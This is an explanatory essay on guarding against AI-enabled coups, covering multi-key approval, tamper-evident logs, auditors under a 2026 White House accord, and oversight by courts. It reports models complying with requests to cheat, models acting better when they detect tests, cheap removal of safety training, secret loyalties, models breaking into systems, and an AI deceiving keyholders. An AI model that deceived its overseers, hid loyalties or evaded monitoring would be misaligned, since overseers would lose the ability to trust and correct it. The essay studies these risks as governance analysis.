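Researchers cannot stage a coup to test these rules, so they test smaller acts of wrongdoing. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models to cheat on someone else's behalf, for example by misreporting income for tax. Most people refused the most blatant requests, even when complying would have earned them money, but the models usually complied. Forbidding the exact form of cheating reduced the models' cheating more than general appeals to honesty did. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better.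 But a model that detects a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its rules, sometimes cheaply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's service for customers, which the company can monitor, but a chief executive who holds the weights could retrain a model without anyone monitoring it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not resist retraining, because nobody can yet verify that an AI's values are good enough to let it overrule people. The constitution also applies only to the models that Anthropic offers for general use, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

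A rule inside a model could stop a minister who only gives the model orders, but not the people who control its training, and restraining them requires someone outside the model.

### Several keys and a log

One way to keep those in control answerable is to require several people to approve any major change to the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version of a government's AI needs approval from three of five keyholders, and that each has a 10% chance of approving an illegitimate change. If they decide independently, such a change would pass about 0.9% of the time. If each also has a 90% chance of approving a legitimate change, that would pass about 99% of the time, so the requirement would rarely block legitimate changes. But if the president appointed all five keyholders and could replace them overnight, they would do little to check the president.

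AI companies already use a simple version of this. In 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. The aim was mainly to stop thieves, and the security standard it applied did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends security that would also stop senior executives. It also wants AI systems that help build new models to refuse to weaken security or insert secret loyalties, and wants auditors to search for such loyalties in the models, their training data and their training code.

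Executives could still remove a safeguard and hide the removal, but a tamper-evident log makes hiding it harder. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every code that follows. An outsider who wrote down yesterday's code can tell if someone has rewritten earlier entries, even without access to their contents. This addresses the power to alter the record, one of the four tests of root-level access.

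The web already works partly this way. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the companies that issue them record them in public logs. In 2015 these logs revealed that a Symantec business had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google demanded stricter checks and later made its browser, Chrome, reject all of Symantec's certificates. The logs exposed the fault, but Symantec faced consequences only because Google controlled a browser that Symantec needed to accept its certificates. A log of AI commands would also miss anything done outside the logged system. The Treasury, for example, could not reconstruct what Thomas Krause had seen on other people's screens.

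Employees can report what a log misses, if they can do so without losing their jobs. California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain safety staff at leading AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, which the law defines largely by deaths and financial damage. An employee who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not know whether the law covered that. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pass laws on whistleblower protection and AI incident reporting. These protections would preserve some of the influence that officials and employees have always had, but they matter less as a company replaces its staff with AI. If AI did almost all the research, hardly anyone would be left to notice and report a problem.

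Limits on internal use could help fill that gap. A company could require its executives to use the same monitored models as everyone else and to explain any request for a model without safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. Executives could break such limits more easily than customers could, so it matters who the auditors work for.

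### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

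The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

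Each company chooses its own auditor, and no commitment announced so far would stop it from dismissing one whose findings it disliked. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore judge controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. These gaps are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards.

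The board committee may not be very independent either. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can choose and replace its directors. A committee of those directors might question him about a safety failure, but it would have trouble overruling him.

A larger limitation is that the accord covers models that misbehave, but not what the companies' own leaders may ask models to do. The companies promise to watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop models from breaking into other systems. These promises are sensible after a year in which models from several of the signatories broke into other systems. But an auditor who found that every control worked would have confirmed only that the models did what the company wanted.

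### Who should pick the auditor?

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on what they find. They should see what the company's own senior risk staff can see, speak directly to the board, and publish their evidence after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. They should also be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that their funding will continue if they report bad news.

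Those conditions would make an honest evaluator harder to silence, but they don't settle who chooses the evaluator. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposed rule that "auditees can pay but not select", along with pooled funding from the industry. The energy company Enron is a warning from financial auditing. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud.

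An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the rule could work. Factories there had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report an illegal level as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

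A smokestack is much easier to measure than a language model, though. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Few people know how to look for a hidden loyalty, and many of them work for the companies that would be audited. A poor audit could be worse than none if it reassured courts and customers. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

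### Strong AI for everyone else

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, wants the public to have powerful AI of its own. In *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay, he compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which only large organisations could afford. A group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that would give ordinary people more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

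Barak does not expect AI to follow the same path by itself, because developers make models more intelligent by using more chips, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford this might capture most of the value. He therefore thinks people and legislators will have to choose to spread power, even if that means giving up some efficiency and safety. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he counts the government, a safety-conscious company and the AI itself among those parties.

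The usual objection to wide access is that it would also help murderers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people had a model that could guide them through making a dangerous virus, and that one in 50 million wanted to use it for that. That would be ten people, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. Checking a government usually takes many people acting together, so wide access could create dangers before it spread political power.

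Barak accepts that the risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when it carried out the data collection that Edward Snowden exposed. Barak wants safeguards that respond to evidence about the risks and about what works, and warns that seeking perfect safety would take away people's liberty. He also doubts that centralised control would lead back to a decentralised future.

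That last point is persuasive, because people with emergency powers can usually find a reason to keep them. The comparison with McCarthyism is weaker, because a spy could not give the means to kill millions to anyone who asked. Barak also works for a company that sells access to AI, though he says the views are his own. He does not explain who would pay for the computers.

Courts, legislatures and newspapers could have access to the strongest models without everyone gaining access to instructions for making a virus. Forethought recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups. A judge could use such a model to examine a supplier's claim that its agents had treated Ana normally, and a reporter could use one to search four million pages of contracts. Such checks would help replace the scrutiny that clerks, auditors and other officials once provided inside the system.

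If a court used an AI model that ran on the company's own computers, the company could refuse service or weaken the answers when a judge began to investigate it. Giving the court its own copy would prevent this, but someone might steal the weights. Open-weight models involve the same trade-off, because nobody can withdraw them, even if they turn out to be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to give courts and legislatures their own secure copies, and give the public strong models with the most dangerous abilities removed.

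These bodies would also need money and staff that the controlling group could not take away. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical subjects for about $22 million a year. The Institute for Progress now wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the executive branch and tests models for the US government. That is about one seven-hundredth of the estimated cost of a single data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

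### Shares, computers and incomes

Owning part of an AI company gives people a share of its profits, but not necessarily a say in what it does. When the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Norway's oil fund does use its votes, but when it opposed a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, more than 75% of the votes supported the package.

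A government could take a larger stake in AI companies, with real voting power. But a government that relied on the dividends would start to resemble an oil state, which depends little on taxpayers. Public shares would restrain the government better if citizens owned them individually, or if a fund independent of the executive held them and had to pay everyone equally.

Alaska shows that officials can cut such payments. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut each payment to $1,022. Three current and former legislators sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the governor had the power to do so. Walker dropped out of his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner,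 Mike Dunleavy, had promised full dividends. Alaskans could punish the cut at the polls, but legislators have still usually paid less than the formula used before the cut would provide.

So Alaskans' votes, not the dividend itself, gave them some power to defend the payments. A controlling group that had nothing to fear from voters could stop paying. It could also pay everyone except its critics, which would leave people with less power than if they had never relied on the income. In Clark and colleagues' game between a citizen and a government, the citizen protested when protesting reduced her payoff by 0.2 and leaving was worth 0.3. Suppose she would also lose an income worth 0.6 if she protested or left. Leaving would then be worth −0.3, the government would know she would not leave, and she would accept her loss without protesting.

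A guaranteed income that nobody could withhold would make it easier for people to challenge those in control. Workers with savings can strike for longer, and a tenant who is sure of next month's rent risks less by testifying against an official. But the income would be secure only if courts could order the payments, banks could make them without the approval of those in control, and police were willing to enforce the orders. Those institutions would be the check on power, and the income would help people use them.

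Publicly owned computers could protect people's ability to leave an AI supplier. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A chipmaker could refuse to sell the state more chips but could not easily take back the ones it had already delivered. The state could still use the computers against its critics, so several universities, cities and libraries would be safer owners than a single ministry.

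### Oversight that strengthens the government

Many of these safeguards against companies would give governments more information and authority. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). One option then under discussion was for the National Security Agency, the director of national intelligence and the White House's cyber office to oversee reviews of new models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a process designed with the companies is not independent.

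A review with serious consequences could also be abused. Officials who know what the best models can do and can order a company to withdraw them, as the Commerce Department did in June, could also demand favours from that company. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the auditors' deadline. Regulation meant to keep executives in check might bring them and the president closer together.

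The White House was also reportedly considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, an option that *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discussed in August. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency supervises it. Such a regulator would be further from the president than a ministry, but closer to the companies.

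Formal independence may not protect a regulator from the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Forethought therefore recommends technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It also proposes that government AI systems should not serve a party, that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought would rather avoid a single central AI project unless other dangers made it necessary, but if a country did create one, it recommends designing the project to resist a coup by its own leaders.

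American states can regulate AI with some independence from the federal government. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents three states' laws as the start of an outside audit system. A president would find it harder to capture several regulators than one, although several are less efficient and companies complain about conflicting rules.

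### Checks that fail together

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that safeguards as different as keyholders, auditors, judges and reporters share a weakness, because they all rely on people being able to understand what they oversee. A central bank knows more about money than most politicians do, but members of parliament can still question its governor, judges can decide whether it broke the law, and newspapers can report that prices have doubled. If the gap in understanding became vast, politicians could not judge the answers, judges could not recognise an abuse, and reporters might not know where to look.

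Rost applies six tests to a superintelligent AI with limited powers of government: whether its authority is legitimate, whether anyone can hold it to account, correct it or contest its decisions, whether its powers stay within limits, and whether the arrangement holds up under stress. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the AI's powers and making the system more resilient. The other two, which are harder to fix, are that citizens could not follow the reasons for decisions about their lives and would live under something able to interfere with them at will. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such power domination, even if the ruler never uses it.

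Rost's argument concerns an AI that itself governs, so it does not apply directly to people who control AI. Judges and reporters have long experience of human greed and ambition, and anyone can understand why a minister might hide the poisoning of a water supply. But the minister's AI could write explanations, legal arguments and false records that no unaided person could untangle.

In the example of the five keyholders, an illegitimate change had a 0.9% chance of passing when they judged it independently. If all five instead ask the same AI what the change does, and it has a 10% chance of deceiving them all into approving, the chance of the change passing rises to about 11%. Adding two more keyholders would barely help if they asked the same AI. Adding an AI adviser from an unrelated supplier would help much more, provided it was capable enough to spot the deception. Most of the other safeguards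 therefore work only if overseers have good AI.

Some checks work even if the people using them know little about what those in power are doing. From 1689, the English Parliament authorised military discipline only for short periods, usually a year at a time. A king who dismissed Parliament would soon have had no legal way to court-martial mutineers. Because this authority expired unless Parliament renewed it, members could check the king without understanding artillery or uncovering a plot. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time.

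Robots do not need courts martial, but engineers could build weapons whose command keys expire unless a legislature renews them. Expiring keys would meet one condition of Rost's test for whether people can correct an institution, which is that overriding it should not require more ability than they have. The safeguard would still fail if one person could change the software that checks the keys, so changes to that software would need approval from several independent keyholders too.

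### Before the leverage goes

All of this has to be in place before a controlling group could manage without everyone else. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise gives a reason to hurry, because the powerful may keep a promise made out of fear only while they are still afraid. AI companies still need employees, customers, building permits and court protection for their property, so people can demand binding rules from them now.

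Powerful people also have their own reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who will end up in control. A chief executive might accept limits on secret loyalties in AI systems because a competitor could otherwise plant one first. Forethought hopes this uncertainty can produce a broad consensus, but anyone who is clearly winning has much less reason to agree.

Acting early is risky because nobody yet knows how to audit a very advanced model, and a detailed law written in 2026 could require the wrong tests for years. That is a good reason to start with measures that would be useful however the technology develops, such as protecting whistleblowers, letting someone other than an AI company choose its auditor, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

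Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that no one person could remove some of them, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces. Others would be harder to remove if they worked well and people understood why they existed. Many would-be autocrats may also never try to seize power unless they see a clear opportunity. This argument is reasonable when someone else controls the safeguard. If a company hires an auditor by 31 December because it promised the White House it would, it could dismiss the auditor in February. If a law required the audit and let employees and customers sue, the company would first have to win over a legislature or a court.
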